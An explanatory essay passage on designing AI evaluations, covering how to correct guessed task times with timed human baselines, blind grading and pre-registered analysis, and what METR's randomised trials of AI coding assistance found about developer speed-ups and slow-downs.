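An evaluator can guess the length of every task, time people on a random subset, and take the geometric mean of the ratios of actual to guessed time. If that mean is 1.4, the evaluator multiplies all the guesses by 1.4, including those for tasks that nobody attempted.

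Given METR's figures for the noise in guesses and attempts, timing one person on each of 40 randomly chosen tasks would estimate this correction to within a factor of 1.5. Timing three people on each task would narrow that only to 1.42, while using the same 120 attempts on 120 different tasks would narrow it to 1.26.

The subset must be random, and the evaluator must keep the tasks that people fail. If the evaluator replaces those tasks with easier ones, the correction will mostly reflect tasks that people can finish. For example, five of METR's 31 longest tasks have measured times, but they would be a poor basis for correcting the estimates for the other 26. Someone had to succeed at each of the five, so they may be unusually manageable.

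The better the guesses predict actual times, the more they help. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), developers forecast how long issues in their own projects would take. For work without AI, the correlation between forecasts and actual times was 0.59. With a correlation of 0.6, guessing the times for 200 tasks and timing 50 of them would estimate the average time about as precisely as timing 68 tasks without guesses. With a correlation of 0.9, it would be about as precise as timing 127 tasks.

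The developers could tell which issues would take longer, but they expected AI to speed up work that it slowed down. Guesses therefore need checking even when they rank tasks well, because they can still be wrong on average.

The essay *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a cheap design that would depend heavily on such guesses. For each new AI model, two or three engineers would do each of about 50 tasks with the model's help, and the evaluator would compare their times with estimates of how long the tasks take without AI. The essay puts the cost at around $10,000 per model, with one engineer per task and an average time of an hour.

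If the unaided estimates were 50% too high, every measured speed-up would also be 50% too high, however many engineers took part. Timing unaided people on a random subset of the tasks would fix this, but it would be expensive. One of the essay's example tasks would take an estimated 80 hours unaided, so a single attempt would cost $12,000 at $150 an hour.

### Equal conditions, blind grading and a fixed analysis

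Random sampling doesn't make a comparison fair if people and agents work under different rules. *Best Practice*, official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, distinguishes how AI models produce answers from how evaluators score them. Scoring should always use the same criteria and graders, but the conditions for producing answers can differ when the aim is to measure each model's best performance.

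In a human baseline study, an engineer can use a familiar editor and an agent can use prompts that suit it, but both should have the same instructions, the same access to documentation, and limits that the evaluator has chosen deliberately. If the evaluator tunes the agent's prompts, they should do so on separate practice tasks and give people practice tasks too, because otherwise the comparison partly measures who was better prepared.

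Human graders should not know who produced each submission. The evaluator can remove names, put all submissions in one format and shuffle them. Agents often have a recognisable style, so it helps to ask graders to guess whether each submission came from a person or an agent. If the study has equal numbers of each and graders are right far more than half the time, the grading was not really blind. Having a second person grade a random subset would show how much scores depend on the grader.

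Automatic scorers avoid this bias but can make other errors. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends validating them against human judgments on a representative sample. It also says that human baselines should be statistically robust and that power analysis can help evaluators judge how many test items they need. Its guidance is for simpler automated tests and doesn't cover agent evaluations, although the network notes that many of the practices apply to them.

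Before collecting data, the evaluator should publish the main estimand, the sample size, any equivalence margin, the rules for excluding attempts, and how failures will be treated. These choices can change the result considerably, as the treatment of failed attempts did for METR's time horizons. An evaluator who makes them after seeing the results can unintentionally favour people or AI.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence of the same problem in the social and behavioural sciences. When other researchers reanalysed published data using different reasonable methods, 74% of the reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion, but only 34% closely matched the original estimate. The guidelines also recommend keeping the same version of the AI model throughout a study, because if it were updated partway through, early and late participants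 would use different systems.

The guidelines recommend a stricter threshold for new claims about AI's effects, p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, on the grounds that false positives would set bad precedents in a young field. For the 10-point gap, this would raise the number of tasks from 253 to 429. That expense is hard to justify for every study. Publishing the interval lets readers apply whichever standard they prefer, and the extra money might be better spent on a second study with new task families.

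The guidelines also provide a template for a claim that stays within its evidence. For a human baseline, it might read: "On one four-hour issue from each of 253 randomly chosen repositories, the agent passed 12 percentage points more often than freelance engineers working without AI (95% interval 5 to 19). Claims about other work or other engineers need more evidence." If an evaluator can't fill in a sentence like this, the claim is probably too broad. The framework is new, and nobody has yet tested whether following it improves studies.

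### Trials of AI assistance

A human baseline compares an agent with a person, while a *randomised trial of AI assistance* compares people who can use AI with people who can't. The two designs can give opposite results. An agent that never finishes a task alone may still save an engineer hours by drafting most of the code, and an agent that passes most tasks alone may still slow down an expert who has to check its work.

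Becker and colleagues ran such a trial for METR between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 issues in projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The issues averaged two hours each. Each developer listed issues and forecast how long each would take, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed for each issue. The developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

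Issues took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated that it had saved 20%. In the raw data, issues with AI took 34% longer, but these issues happened to be somewhat harder according to the forecasts. The analysis was able to adjust for this because the developers had made their forecasts before the coin flip.

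The trial is good evidence that early-2025 tools slowed these developers on their own projects. Becker and colleagues caution against generalising further and note that their results are compatible with large speed-ups on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

*modelling variation in the metr uplift study* estimates how much the result might change in other trials. It assumes that the true effect varies as much across trials of AI assistance as it does across trials in medicine and economics. On that assumption, 95% of repeat trials would find effects between a 55% reduction in time and a 193% increase. One trial isn't enough to measure this variation, so the range depends on the figure borrowed from those fields. But it shows how much uncertainty an ordinary confidence interval can leave out when a claim extends to new settings.

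METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but AI tools had improved and many developers no longer wanted to work without them. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain that this made the results unreliable, because developers who expected the most from AI were more likely to stay out of the study. METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

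The follow-up covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced completion times by 18% for the ten developers from the original trial, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, it estimates a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

The interval for the new developers is about a third narrower than the original trial's, but the evidence is weaker because 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on submitted tasks and 50% on the ones held back, which account for 30% of developers' unaided working time. The overall saving would be about 18%, well outside the interval.

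Randomisation did not solve this selection problem because the developers had already chosen which tasks to submit. It also can't prevent people from dropping out afterwards. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to the condition without AI. Others found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates.

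Surveys don't require people to work without AI, but they rely on people's own judgment. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median reported change in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times. METR is sceptical of the size of this effect. It also distinguishes the speed-up on tasks people did before AI, the speed-up on tasks they do now, and the change in the value of their work. These can differ greatly if people use AI for work they would not otherwise have done.

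A newer design gives every participant an AI model and randomises which one they get. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

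Nobody had to work without AI or choose which tasks to submit, so the design avoids the follow-up trial's main problems. However, it measures the gain from a newer model, not the total gain over unaided work. The pilot also used only one task, so estimating how the speed-up varies across research tasks would require repeating the pilot on perhaps 20 or 30 of them, chosen randomly.
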